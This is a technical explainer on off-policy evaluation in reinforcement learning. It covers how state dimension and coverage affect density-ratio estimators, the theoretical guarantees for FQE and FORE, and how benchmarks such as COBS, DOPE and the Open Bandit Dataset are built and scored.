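High-dimensional states could hurt a density-ratio method in three ways. The exact ratios may be so uneven that a few transitions determine the estimate. The ratios may be moderate but require more data to learn than is available. Or some ratios may not exist, because the target policy visits states that the data never cover. More data of the same kind helps with uneven ratios and slow learning, but not with missing states.

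### When the exact ratios are too uneven

Suppose we somehow had the exact ratio $w$ for every transition in a log. The estimate would still be an average of $N$ noisy terms, and the noise depends on the second moment of the ratio:

$$m_2=\mathbb{E}_D\big[w(s,a)^2\big]$$

The ratios average 1, so $m_2$ is at least 1, and it equals 1 only when the target policy's occupancy matches the data exactly. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the transitions are independent, the variance of the estimate is at most $m_2/N$. *Importance Sampling* (Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues, 2015) proves a similar bound of $4m_2/N$ on the mean squared error of the version that divides by the sum of the weights. So $N/m_2$ serves as an effective sample size. In the earlier two-state example, $m_2$ is 1.52, so 1,000 transitions count as about 656 equally weighted ones.

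Now let the state have $d$ independent coordinates, each normally distributed with variance 1. Every coordinate has mean 0 in the data and mean 0.5 under the target policy. The ratio for one coordinate is $e^{0.5x-0.125}$, and its second moment is

$$\mathbb{E}_D\big[e^{x-0.25}\big]=e^{0.5-0.25}=e^{0.25}\approx 1.28$$

Ratios of independent coordinates multiply, and so do their second moments, which gives $m_2=e^{0.25d}$.

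| State variables | Second moment | Logged transitions | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.5 | 40,000 | 11,500 |
| 17 | 70 | 300,000 | 4,300 |
| 67 | 19 million | 3 million | 0.16 |

If two state distributions differ by half a standard deviation on every coordinate, they overlap by about 80% on any one coordinate but by only 4% on 67 coordinates together. The mismatch compounds across coordinates in the same way that trajectory weights compound across time steps, which makes those weights unusable in long episodes. Density ratios remove the product over time steps but still involve the product over coordinates.

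The effective sample size of 0.16 comes from the theoretical second moment, to which extremely rare transitions contribute most. Practitioners usually compute effective sample size from the observed weights instead, as $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, which can never fall below 1. In the 67-variable case, about 5.5% of the target policy's occupancy lies in states with a ratio above 3 million, and a log of 3 million transitions has only a 2% chance of containing any of them. If the log contains none, the estimate for a constant reward of 1 would average about 0.95, with a standard error of about 0.2. That is roughly the precision of 25 equally weighted transitions, which is more than 0.16 but still very few for a log of 3 million.

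Agapiou and colleagues also cite a result that requires a smaller sample size. When the logarithm of the ratio is concentrated around its mean, the sample size needed to control the average absolute error is roughly the exponential of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. In the Gaussian example the divergence is $0.125d$, which halves the exponent, but the required sample size still grows exponentially with $d$. All of these figures assume independent transitions. Neighbouring steps of an episode resemble each other, so a real log usually provides less information than the same number of independent transitions.

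Ratios can also become extreme with very few variables. In the noisiest Reacher test of DualDICE, where the noise was 0.1 for the target policy and 0.4 for the behaviour policy, the action ratio has a second moment of 2.9 per action coordinate. If the target policy's noise were 0.01, the second moment would be 28. If the target policy had no noise, the ratio would not exist, because the behaviour policy would have zero probability of taking the target policy's exact actions.

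### Why real tasks can be kinder

The Gaussian example is close to a worst case because every coordinate shifts and the coordinates are independent, so each shift adds to the difference between the two distributions. If every pair of the 67 coordinates instead had a correlation of 0.5, and all the means still rose by 0.5, the second moment of the density ratio would fall from 19 million to 1.6. The coordinates would then tend to rise and fall together, so the logged data would already contain many states in which all of them are high.

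Correlation can also increase the exponent. If half of the means rise by 0.5 and the other half fall by 0.5, the exponent doubles, because the target policy visits combinations of values that the data rarely contain. A policy that runs slightly faster with the same gait may resemble the favourable case, while a policy with a new gait may resemble the unfavourable one.

The number of coordinates also matters less if most of them barely shift. With mean shifts of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, the second moment stays below 1.4 however many coordinates we add. Agapiou and colleagues argue that it is meaningless to say importance sampling suffers from a curse of dimensionality until someone defines "dimension". In the linear Gaussian problems they study, the number of samples needed depends on an intrinsic dimension, which can be much smaller than the number of variables. A short video clip of Cartpole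 has thousands of pixels, but if it determines the 4 underlying variables and contains no other information, its exact density ratios are the same as those of the variables. These ratios may still be hard for a network to learn from pixels alone.

Basing the weights on rewards can also help. In *Marginal Density Ratio for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, Taufiq, Doucet and colleagues (2023) study one-step decisions and weight each reward by how much more often it occurs under the target policy than under the behavior policy. They prove that the shift in rewards is never larger than the joint shift in contexts and actions. With exact weights, their estimator therefore never has higher variance than one that uses action ratios. If the action has no effect on the reward, a plain average is correct and action ratios only add noise.

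If the reward in the 67-variable example depended on only 5 coordinates, we could likewise use the ratio for those 5, which has a second moment of 3.5. More generally, merging states never raises the variance of the exact ratio. In a sequential problem, however, we have to learn this smaller ratio from the balance equation. The 5 coordinates have their own balance equation only if the other 62 do not affect how they change, directly or through the policy's actions.

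### What the guarantees require

Proofs that an estimator converges to the right answer usually require two or three conditions. The first is coverage, often in the strict form of *concentrability*, which bounds the density ratio by a constant. This is stronger than requiring the ratio to have a finite second moment. As *Off-Policy Fitted Q-Evaluation with Differentiable Function Approximators* (2022) points out, two Gaussians with equal variances and different means have an unbounded ratio, but its second moment is finite.

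*Realizability* means that the class of functions we search, such as all the functions a given network can represent, contains the true answer, which is the value function for FQE and the ratio for a density-ratio method. *Completeness* is more demanding. Whichever function in the class a round of FQE starts from, the class must also contain the function that the round tries to fit. A larger network makes realizability more plausible but can make completeness fail more badly, as *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) notes, because each added function brings a new regression target that the class must also contain.

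*Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2026) gives a small example of how FQE's error can grow without completeness. There are six upper states and one lower state. A single feature equals 0.1 in the upper states and 1 in the lower one, and the true value function is exactly this feature, so FQE has to learn only one coefficient, whose correct value is 1. The upper states make up 95% of the data, but the target policy soon moves to the lower state and spends 79% of its time there. FQE mostly fits upper states to targets computed at the lower state, where the feature is ten times as large. Even with unlimited data, any error in the coefficient grows by a factor of 2.1 per round, or about 1,700 in ten rounds.

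Saddle-point density-ratio methods have a similar weakness, because the class of functions used to test the balance equation must be rich enough to detect every wrong ratio in the ratio class. Some proofs state this requirement as a completeness condition linking the two classes.

### Fitted occupancy-ratio evaluation

Van der Laan and Kallus proposed a method in July 2026 that needs no completeness condition. Like the variational power method, fitted occupancy-ratio evaluation (FORE) repeatedly passes weight forward by one step of the target policy, but it fits the logarithm of the ratio, $h$, with a different loss:

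$$h_{k+1}=\arg\min_h\ \log\mathbb{E}_D\big[e^{h(s,a)}\big]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[h(s_0,a_0)\big]-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_D\big[w_k(s,a)\,h(s',a')\big]$$

The new ratio is $e^{h_{k+1}}$, rescaled to average 1 over the data. The loss is convex in $h$, and the method uses no second network for balance checks.

The proof depends on measuring error by KL divergence in both steps. An exact update multiplies the KL divergence from the true ratio by at most $\gamma$. Minimising the loss then picks the member of the class closest to the updated ratio in KL divergence. If the class of log-ratios is convex and contains the true one, this step cannot move the estimate further from the true ratio. FQE lacks this guarantee because its value update reliably shrinks errors when they are averaged over the target policy's occupancy, but its regression averages them over the data. In the seven-state example,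 FORE converges to the true ratios of 0.22 and 15.8. Weighting FQE's regression by those ratios lowers the growth factor from 2.1 to 0.8, so the error shrinks.

In return, the ratio itself must meet several conditions. The data must cover both the target policy's starting state-action pairs and the pairs it reaches one step after any logged transition. The true ratio must be in the class, or close to it, and must be positive wherever there are data. The "always heat" policy violates positivity because hours without heating have a ratio of zero, but we could drop those hours before fitting.

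The theory also requires every log-ratio in the class to stay within some distance $R$ of its average, and the constants in the error bound grow with powers of $1+e^{2R}$. If we cut off the log-ratio in the Gaussian example at three standard deviations, $e^{2R}$ is about 820 for 5 variables, 240,000 for 17 and 46 billion for 67. The upper bound on the error may be very loose, but with constants this large it guarantees little for high-dimensional problems.

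Learning also slows as dimension grows. For log-ratios with $s$ derivatives on a $d$-dimensional input, the bound on the squared value error shrinks as $n^{-2s/(2s+d)}$, apart from logarithmic factors. With $s=10$, reducing the bound tenfold takes about 18 times as much data in 5 dimensions and 71 times as much in 17. In 67 dimensions, the result covers only functions with more than 33 derivatives. Ordinary regression has the same kind of rate, so the slowdown is not specific to ratios.

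Structure in the density ratio can remove most of this difficulty. If the log-ratio is a linear function of $d$ known features, the bound shrinks like $d\log n/n$. The Gaussian example has this form, so only 67 coefficients are needed to describe its ratio. Such a ratio might be fairly easy to learn but still vary too much to be of much use.

Van der Laan and Kallus acknowledge that in high-dimensional continuous spaces, or with nearly deterministic target policies, estimating the ratio may be as hard as estimating the value function, or harder. Removing the completeness requirement eliminates only one obstacle and does not make high-dimensional ratios small or simple.

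### When the data never reach some states

A November 2026 survey by Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, distinguishes thin overlap from missing coverage. With thin overlap, the ratio exists but has no upper limit, and its second moment may be finite, as in the Gaussian example, or infinite. If the data have a standard deviation of 1 and the target policy's states have one of 1.5, the second moment is infinite even with a single variable. Capping the ratios is a reasonable response. Chen and colleagues cite a result that a doubly robust estimator with capped ratios is consistent even in this case, although it converges more slowly.

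Capping does not help with missing coverage. If the target policy reaches states that the behaviour policy never visited, reweighting the data cannot reveal the rewards there. The capped estimate will still look stable, and Chen and colleagues say that missing coverage is commonly misdiagnosed as merely high variance. The opposite mistake is to report only wide bounds when the overlap is small but nonzero, which discards information.

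They also warn that occupancy ratios do not necessarily solve weak overlap, because the long-run distributions can overlap weakly too. At least in the undiscounted case, these ratios also require the process to settle down quickly enough for long-run averages to be meaningful. They also let us estimate fewer quantities. For example, a hospital may want to know the chance that a patient's oxygen falls below some level within 48 hours, which a long-run average over states does not contain. We could add the elapsed time and a record of past low readings to the state, but that would increase its dimension.

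When coverage is missing, the target policy's value can usually be estimated only as a range. Van der Laan and Kallus extend FORE to count only the rewards the target policy earns before it first reaches an uncovered state-action pair. If rewards are never negative, this gives a lower bound on the value. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the covered part accounts for 90% of the discounted time, and it contributes 0.6 to the normalised value. The full value then lies between 0.6 and 0.7.

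In simulations with missing coverage and 10,000 transitions, the extension had a median error of 0.007 for the covered part of the value, against 0.124 for ordinary FORE with capped ratios. The comparison is a little unfair because ordinary FORE does not aim to estimate that quantity, but it shows that capping is a poor substitute for identifying the missing states. The extension must learn a coverage classifier, and its guarantee requires that classifier to be accurate for every candidate ratio, a condition resembling completeness.

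### Limits for value-based methods

FQE doesn't use density ratios, so a huge second moment need not hurt it. Duan and Wang (2020), in *Minimax-Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation*, show that its error depends on a restricted measure of the shift, which counts only what functions in the chosen class $\mathcal F$ can detect:

$$\max_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[f]\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}_D[f^2]}$$

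If $\mathcal F$ contained every function, this quantity would be $m_2$. For linear functions of the Gaussian coordinates, it is only $1+0.25d$, or 17.75 when $d=67$. By this measure, 3 million transitions have an effective sample size of about 169,000. Duan and Wang also prove that no method can do much better under their conditions.

This large saving requires both a linear value function and a complete function class, meaning that every FQE update of a linear function is also linear. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, construct a case without completeness. The value function of every policy is exactly linear in $d$ known features, and the data cover all feature directions as evenly as possible. Any method that assumes only these two properties needs on the order of $(d/2)^H$ samples to evaluate a policy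 over $H$ steps. With 10 features and 10 steps, that is about 10 million. The number of states grows only in proportion to $dH$, so the sample requirement is large because estimation errors multiply at each step, as in the seven-state example, and not because there are too many states.

Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that value-based methods can fail even when density ratios are bounded, which covering the features does not ensure. In their example, no ratio exceeds 16, and the method is given two candidate value functions, one of which is correct. The number of samples needed still grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states. A state made of $d$ yes-or-no variables can take $2^d$ values, so the cube root is about 50 for 17 variables and 5 million for 67.

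In this construction, the action under evaluation leads to a random member of a hidden set of "planted" states. Each planted state leads to a reward of 1 with some probability and otherwise to nothing. The log samples both planted and unplanted states, without labels. In one version, half of the states are planted and the probability is 1/4, while in the other, a quarter are planted and the probability is 1/2. One in eight logged transitions from these states leads to the reward in both versions, but the action is worth twice as much in the second. The logged rewards also look the same, because the only state whose reward differs never appears in the log as a starting point. Telling the versions apart requires repeated visits to the same states, and these are rare in a large state space.

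The unplanted states in this example are unreachable, so they could not appear in a log from real policies. Foster and colleagues therefore prove a second result, about learning a good policy, for logs that real policies produce. The number of samples required can then grow roughly with the cube root of the number of states, or with a quantity exponential in the ratio limit or in the effective horizon if that is smaller.

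Density-ratio methods face the same lower bound if they start with the same information. The exact ratio would solve the problem immediately, because it is zero on every unplanted state. But the method would need a class of ratios that includes the one for the right planted set, and without prior knowledge, the class needs a member for every possible set. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that ratio classes lead to positive results elsewhere, but the error bounds in those results depend on the size of the class, which is exponentially large here.

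Theory therefore cannot predict which method will perform best on a given task. The guarantees for FQE and for density-ratio methods rest on different conditions, and we cannot confirm from logged data that a network class contains the true ratio or is complete. Even when the conditions are known, the ranking of the methods can be surprising.

In another test by van der Laan and Kallus, with one state variable, one action variable and 10,000 transitions, the function classes contained both the true ratio and the true value function. Linear FQE diverged, with a typical error of about 42,000. FORE estimated the ratios more accurately than DualDICE or minimax weight learning, another saddle-point method. But its value estimate had an error of 0.43, compared with 0.32 for minimax weight learning, because errors in the ratios cancel or add up depending on the rewards they multiply. FQE reweighted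 with FORE's ratios had an error of 0.05, and a minimax method that learns the value function had an error of 0.025.

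## How the benchmarks are built and scored

Researchers cannot predict from theory which estimator will do best on a given task, so they test estimators on tasks where they can find the target policy's true value. To build a benchmark, they choose the tasks, the source of the logged data, the target policies, a way to obtain those policies' true values, and a metric. These choices affect which estimators appear to do well, and some matter especially for density-ratio methods.

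The true values are the hardest part to obtain. As *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026) points out, they depend on the outcomes of actions that nobody took, which ordinary logs do not contain. Most benchmarks therefore use simulators, where running the target policy takes only computing time.

### Discrete actions and pixel images in COBS

Voloshin and colleagues built the Caltech OPE Benchmarking Suite (COBS) with eight environments, each with a finite set of actions. In the smallest, Graph, an episode is a walk of 4 or 16 steps through a small graph, and the state is the current position. A variant, Graph-POMDP, omits some of that information from the log, so the recorded observations no longer have the Markov property. Episodes last 25 steps in Gridworld and 250 in Mountain Car, where a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The longest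 episodes, at 1,000 steps, are in the Atari racing game Enduro, where the states are screen images. Voloshin and colleagues say they chose Enduro for its sparse rewards, but their table of environments lists its rewards as dense.

COBS is a software package that generates logs on demand, so its users can change one condition at a time. They can vary the episode length, the randomness of the environment, the amount of data, the gap between the two policies and how the state is represented. For example, Mountain Car can represent the state as a node in a graph, as a position and a velocity, or as pixels. Gridworld comes with and without pixels.

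The pixel versions in COBS come closest to testing the effect of state dimension. In Mountain Car, replacing position and velocity with images adds many more inputs but leaves the car's behaviour unchanged. As with the video clip of Cartpole, the exact density ratios need not change, and if they don't, any loss of accuracy comes from having to learn them from pixels. The graph version of Mountain Car is a less controlled comparison because it also changes the starting state and the number of simulator steps per action.

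Because the images in Pixel-Gridworld represent a simple grid, researchers can also calculate the exact density ratios and compare them with the learned ones. If a benchmark supplies only the true value, researchers can tell that an estimate is wrong, but not whether the ratios were wrong or their errors happened to add up badly for one reward function.

COBS uses two kinds of policies. Some choose each action with a fixed probability, whatever the state. Others follow a trained policy most of the time and act at random on a set share of steps. Voloshin and colleagues measure the gap between two policies as the largest ratio of their action probabilities, raised to the power of the episode length. If the largest ratio comes from an action that the target policy takes with probability 0.9 and the behaviour policy with probability 0.5, the gap is $1.8^4\approx 10.5$ for 4 steps and about 12,000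 for 16 steps.

This figure is an upper limit on the trajectory weights, so it is a sensible guide to how hard a problem is for trajectory importance sampling, but a poor one for density-ratio methods. The two-state example used the same probabilities, and its largest density ratio was 3.24 even in very long episodes.

Every policy in COBS gives every action some probability, a condition known as full support. The log can in principle contain anything the target policy might do, though in practice it may not. If a state is reachable only through one particular sequence of 20 actions, with three to choose from each time, a uniformly random policy completes the sequence about once in 3.5 billion attempts. COBS can therefore test thin overlap, even overlap so thin that a real log would miss the state entirely. But Voloshin and colleagues did not set out to study missing coverage, which they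 list among the benchmark's gaps along with hidden variables that influence both actions and outcomes.

The suite compares 33 estimators in both the earlier version of the study and the one published in 2021. Four are forms of trajectory importance sampling, eight are what Voloshin and colleagues call direct methods, and 21 are hybrids that combine each of seven of the direct methods with trajectory weights in three ways. Both versions include only one density-ratio method, the kernel method of Liu and colleagues, which counts as a direct method here. The later version mentions the DICE family but treats the kernel method as its representative. Because the two have very different requirements and weaknesses, COBS results are only indirect evidence about DICE.

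### Continuous control in DOPE

Fu and colleagues' Deep Off-Policy Evaluation benchmark (DOPE) consists mostly of simulated robot tasks with continuous actions. Everyone uses the same fixed log files. Each task has between 10 and 96 candidate policies, so researchers can test policy selection as well as accuracy. The benchmark's two halves are named after the collections of logged data they are based on.

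The first half, RL Unplugged, has nine tasks. Its logs come from agents that were still learning, so they contain both failures and successes. Fu and colleagues trained the candidate policies on these same logs, using four learning algorithms, and saved snapshots of each policy during training. The candidates should therefore behave much like the policies that generated the logs. This half was meant to test how well estimators perform on harder tasks when the data are close to ideal.

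| Task in RL Unplugged | State variables | Action variables | Logged transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole swing-up | 5 | 1 | 40,000 |
| Finger turn | 12 | 2 | 500,000 |
| Cheetah run | 17 | 6 | 300,000 |
| Fish swim | 24 | 5 | 200,000 |
| Manipulator (two tasks) | 44 | 5 | 1.5 million |
| Humanoid run | 67 | 21 | 3 million |

The tasks differ in too many ways to show the effect of state dimension alone. The humanoid has 13 times as many state variables as Cartpole, but it also has 21 times as many action variables, 75 times as much data, more complicated physics, and different candidate policies. If an estimator does worse on the humanoid, any of these differences could be the reason, and the extra data could hide an effect of dimension.

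Every candidate in this half of DOPE is trained on the same log used to evaluate it, so even importance sampling with exact action probabilities could be biased.

One of the four algorithms, D4PG, produces deterministic policies. With continuous actions, such policies generally have no exact density ratio, so a density-ratio method can still output estimates, but there is no exact ratio for them to converge to. For trajectory importance sampling, Fu and colleagues add noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to deterministic policies. They also have to estimate the behaviour policy's action probabilities by imitation, because DOPE deliberately omits them.

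Noise that small leaves the ratios extreme. In the Reacher example, the ratio's second moment was 28 per action coordinate. With independent noise on the humanoid's 21 action variables, the same mismatch would give a second moment of roughly $10^{30}$, even without any difference in the states. High-dimensional actions alone can make the weights unusable, so the number of action variables matters in DOPE as well as the number of state variables.

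The second half, D4RL, is meant to be closer to practice. Its logs come from random policies, half-trained policies, experts, human demonstrators and route planners. The candidate policies are mostly snapshots from separate training runs and range from nearly random to expert. An expert's log may contain almost none of the behavior of an early snapshot, and a random policy's log may contain none of the states an expert usually visits.

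For the running robots HalfCheetah, Walker2D and Ant, D4RL has five logs per robot and the same 11 candidate policies for each log, so researchers can change only the data while keeping the robot, state dimension and policies fixed. A difference in accuracy between an expert log and a random log of HalfCheetah can't come from the number of state variables, which is 17 in both. This complements the Mountain Car comparison, which keeps the policies the same and changes the representation.

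Other tasks in this half combine several difficulties. A simulated robot hand opens doors, hammers nails, twirls a pen and moves a ball, with 39 to 46 state variables and 24 to 30 action variables. The logs of human demonstrations contain only 5,000 to 11,000 transitions. In the AntMaze tasks, a four-legged robot follows a planner that stores the waypoints it has already passed. The logged actions therefore depend on more than the current state, which violates the assumption of any estimator that models the behaviour policy as a function of the state alone.

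### What "high-dimensional" means in DOPE

DOPE's observations are body and sensor readings, such as joint positions, joint velocities and the location of a target, rather than images. Difficulty processing images therefore can't explain why a density-ratio method fails on DOPE. Fu and colleagues describe most of the tasks as high-dimensional, and 67 or 111 variables is a lot for a physical system, but even a small photograph contains thousands of numbers.

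The "high-dimensional" label is also rather loose. Fu and colleagues apply it to Hopper, a one-legged robot with 11 state variables, but not to AntMaze, which has 29, including the robot's position in the maze. The Ant task has the most state variables in the benchmark, 111, but it uses the same robot as AntMaze, and most of the extra variables are readings of contact forces. The number of state variables depends partly on what the simulator's designers chose to report, so it is a crude measure of how hard the density ratios are to learn.

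Images and sensor readings can be difficult for different reasons. Neighbouring pixels are highly redundant, and a network has to find the few underlying quantities that matter. In a list of joint angles and velocities, most entries carry separate information, and a new policy may shift many of them at once. The Gaussian example, which shifts every coordinate slightly, is more relevant to sensor readings. COBS mainly tests the image case and DOPE the sensor case, so results from one do not necessarily apply to the other.

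### True values are estimates too

Both benchmarks take a target policy's true value to be its average return over many simulator runs. COBS uses 10,000 runs, and DOPE uses at least 1,000, adding more if the error bar is still wider than 0.666. If the runs are independent and their returns have a standard deviation of 20, the standard error is 0.2 for COBS and 0.63 for DOPE's minimum of 1,000 runs. If the standard deviation is 100 and the error bar is one standard error, DOPE needs about 22,500 runs to bring the error bar down to 0.666.

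This is precise enough for judging errors of 10 or 50 points. Ranking requires more precision, because two candidates whose values differ by less than the error bar may be in the wrong order in the reference. An estimator that ranks them correctly could then get a lower score.

The true value also depends on the discount factor. DOPE's results use 0.995, which gives a reward 200 steps away a little over a third of the weight of an immediate one. The resulting value is exact, but it isn't quite what someone wants to measure if they care about the total undiscounted reward over a whole episode.

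### How the metrics work

COBS judges accuracy by relative mean squared error. For a policy with true value $V$ and estimates $\hat V_1,\dots,\hat V_m$ from $m$ separately generated logs, it is

$$\text{relative MSE}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{(\hat V_i-V)^2}{V^2}$$

Voloshin and colleagues use ten logs for each experiment. Dividing the squared error by $V^2$ lets them combine tasks with different reward scales, but it makes the metric depend on where the reward scale places zero. An error of 10 on a policy worth 50 gives 0.04. Adding a constant to the rewards so that the policy is worth 150 leaves the decision problem unchanged, but the same error then gives 0.004. If the true value is close to zero, even a small error can produce a large score.

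Their second metric, near-top frequency, is the share of experiments in which an estimator's error is within 10% of the best. It is easy to interpret, but it ignores how far an estimator falls outside that margin. If the best relative error is 0.010, errors of 0.012 and 1,000 count the same. The metric also depends on which other estimators are tested. Adding a very accurate hybrid can lower the near-top frequency of every other estimator without changing their estimates.

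Each COBS experiment has a single target policy, so neither metric says anything about choosing between candidates. DOPE has one metric for accuracy and two for choice. *Absolute error* is the distance between the estimate and the true value, $|V-\hat V|$, which is less sensitive to occasional wild estimates than a squared error. *Rank correlation* compares the order of the estimates with the order of the true values. If there are $N$ policies with no ties, and $d_i$ is the difference between policy $i$'s two ranks, it equals

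$$1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

It is 1 when the two orders agree completely, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 on average for random guesses. *Regret@k* is the value of the best candidate minus the value of the best one among the $k$ that the estimator ranks highest:

$$\text{regret@}k=\max_{i}V_i-\max_{j\in\text{top }k}V_j$$

Suppose there are four candidates with true values of 10, 40, 70 and 100, and two estimators evaluate all of them.

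| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | Policy D | Mean absolute error | Rank correlation | Regret@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 10 | 40 | 70 | 100 | | | |
| First estimator | 60 | 90 | 120 | 150 | 50 | 1 | 0 |
| Second estimator | 12 | 42 | 95 | 80 | 12.25 | 0.8 | 30 |

The first estimator overestimates every policy's value by 50 points. It still ranks the policies correctly, so deploying the one with the highest estimate gives the best policy. But if a policy needs an estimated value of at least 80 to be used, policies B and C both pass, even though B, with an estimate of 90, has a true value of 40.

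The second estimator has about a quarter of the error. It correctly rejects policy B, but it swaps the top two and ranks policy C first, so the regret is 30. It also wrongly passes policy C, which misses the safety threshold by only 10 points. Regret@2 is zero for both estimators because both rank policy D in their top two.

The first situation occurs in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), which reports measured and estimated success rates for agents built on large language models. In one group of five agent policies, the measured rates ran from 6.5% to 16.5% and the estimates from 36% to 51%. The estimates were about 34 percentage points too high on average, but their rank correlation with the measured rates was 0.9. They would therefore be a good basis for choosing which agent to test next, but a very poor one for predicting how often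 it succeeds.

An estimator with no information is a useful baseline for these scores. If it assigned 55, the average true value, to every policy in the example, its mean absolute error would be 30, which is lower than the first estimator's, but it would be useless for selecting a policy. Picking one policy at random would give an average regret@1 of 45, and picking two would give an average regret@2 of 20. A regret@2 of 20 is therefore no better than chance in this example, even though it is small relative to the best value of 100.

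Regret@k for $k$ above 1 also assumes that someone will test the top $k$ policies and keep the best. It does not penalize a dangerous policy among those $k$. A later metric, SharpeRatio@k, is meant to correct this.

Rank correlation is unreliable with few candidate policies. If an estimator ranks $N$ policies at random, the correlation has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{N-1}$, which is 0.1 for 96 policies but 0.32 for the 11 in most D4RL tasks. With 11 policies, a random ranking would score 0.5 or more about 6% of the time, so one such score on one task is weak evidence of skill.

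The choice of candidate policies also affects how hard they are to rank. Snapshots from a single training run tend to improve steadily, so ranking them mostly means separating weak policies from strong ones. If an expert policy generated the log, it might be enough to measure how closely each candidate matches the logged actions, without estimating its value. Choosing between five competent policies from different sources could be much harder, and is closer to the problem an engineer faces before a launch.

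To average over tasks, Fu and colleagues rescale the values so that the worst candidate scores 0 and the best scores 1. In the four-policy example, this divides every error by 90, so the first estimator's error of 50 becomes 0.56. If the candidates' values ranged only from 97 to 100, an error of 3 would become 1. A normalised error may therefore be large because the estimator is inaccurate or only because the candidates' values are very close.

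### Real users in the Open Bandit Dataset

Estimators that work in simulators may not work on data from people. *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (Saito, Matsutani and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with data from two policies that both ran on a real website. For seven days in November 2019, the Japanese fashion shop ZOZOTOWN randomly assigned each display of recommendations to one policy or the other. One picked items uniformly at random, and the other, Bernoulli Thompson sampling, favoured items with a good record of clicks but continued to try others.

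Researchers can use the log of one policy to estimate the click rate of the other, then compare the estimate with the measured rate. In the campaign that covered all items, users clicked on 0.35% (±0.010 percentage points) of the random policy's recommendations and 0.50% (±0.004 percentage points) of the other policy's. The dataset has nearly 27 million records and includes the probability with which each policy showed each item. Earlier public logs from Criteo and Yahoo! each came from a single policy, so researchers could not check an estimate against the measured rate of a second policy.

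The dataset covers three campaigns with two policies each, which allows six tests of accuracy. It provides little information about ranking, because an order of two policies is either right or wrong.

More importantly for density-ratio methods, the dataset has no long episodes. Saito and colleagues treat each recommendation as a separate decision that doesn't affect which user arrives next. Both policies therefore face the same distribution of users, and the density ratio is the ratio of their action probabilities, which the dataset supplies. A record can describe its user and items with as many as 84 variables, more than the humanoid's 67, but no estimator has to learn how a policy changes the distribution of those variables over time. Good results on this dataset are some evidence that an estimator works on real behaviour, but almost no evidence that it can learn occupancy ratios.

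### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Several recent benchmarks address gaps left by COBS and DOPE. *JUBILEE* (Prado, de Jesus and colleagues, 2026) simulates debt collection to study hidden causes. Each simulated world has a million loans, of which only about 4% recover in a year. Borrowers have traits that the log does not record, such as how hard they are to reach. A switch determines whether these traits influence who receives a text, a call or a visit. The traits affect repayment either way, so the version with the switch off serves as a control.

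When the switch was on, estimators that used the ordinary log undervalued a policy of visiting every borrower by about a fifth. Under the strongest hidden influence, five of them were all about $121 too low and agreed to within 30 cents. Their formulas are almost algebraically identical when action probabilities are counted from the same coarse table, so their agreement was not evidence of accuracy. The log also includes about 59,000 decisions per world that were made at random and marked as such, so that estimators can avoid this bias. Fewer than 1,500 of these match any one target policy, and the resulting intervals were about three times as wide.

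Prado and colleagues also take more care than most to make the true values precise. They simulate three separate populations of a million borrowers and test every candidate policy on the same borrowers with the same random draws, so luck that affects two policies equally cancels out when their values are compared. The standard error was at most $1.88 for a single policy's value and at most $0.61 for the difference between two policies. The best policy led the runner-up by at least $12.20.

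In *JUBILEE*, the visiting policy ranked last of four by the benchmark's main score but first by simulated cash. The main score applies the discount offered in the first month to any repayment in the next nine months, even if the borrower later accepted a different offer. The cash measure uses the offer in force when the borrower paid. Neither subtracts the cost of the visit. Estimators cannot be used to determine which reward is right, and a benchmark's "best policy" is best only under the definition its designers chose.

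The candidate policies in *JUBILEE* choose only the first month's action, and the logging policy chooses the rest, so the benchmark does not test occupancy ratios either. *DECODE*, a companion project by Prado, de Souza and colleagues (2026), does involve sequential decisions. Each borrower has a hidden state of six numbers, and the decision-maker receives two noisy readings of it every month. The equations are known, and researchers can replace one piece of a system's information at a time to find out how much it matters. So far the project has compared decision-making systems, not estimators of a policy's value, but it allows the kind of controlled experiment that DOPE's fixed files don't.

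Hospitals still lack a comparable resource. *Beyond Prediction* (2025), a survey of reinforcement learning in healthcare, found that evaluation was largely inconsistent between studies and called for a standard benchmark. *APRIL* (2025) works around the problem with MIMIC-IV, a large database of hospital records. It divides patients into two groups, such as women and men or patients given low and high doses, and uses the second group's average reward as the true value, which estimators must predict from the first group's data. The data are real, but the groups may differ in biology as well as treatment, so an estimator could correctly predict how the second group's treatment would work on the first group and still appear wrong.

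Benchmarks for language models mostly have short episodes. *OTROPE* (2026) uses comparisons that involve other models to estimate how often people would prefer one model's answers, and obtains the true value by averaging known preferences over a separate set of comparisons. *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* describes OfflinePrompts, which combines real film-rating data with generated text and a simulator of users' reactions trained on real ratings. Both benchmarks are difficult because the number of possible texts is enormous, not because changes in the states that a policy visits accumulate.

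For long episodes with continuous states, researchers still rely heavily on DOPE. *STITCH-OPE* (2025) tests a new estimator on D4RL logs with ten target policies per task and episodes of 768 steps, and scores it by rank correlation, regret@1 and the logarithm of the root mean squared error. In *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used Hopper to test methods that choose between estimators. They needed candidate value functions of varying quality, and training these with FQE had proved unstable, so they ran the target policy in several altered copies of the simulator. This let them control the errors in the value functions without training a network.

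## What the broad comparisons found

Density-ratio methods did much better in COBS than in DOPE. In COBS, the kernel method of Liu and colleagues was among the three estimators, out of 33, that most often performed near the top. In DOPE, two newer density-ratio methods usually ranked candidate policies no better than a random order would. The benchmarks differ in many ways, so the gap has no single obvious cause.

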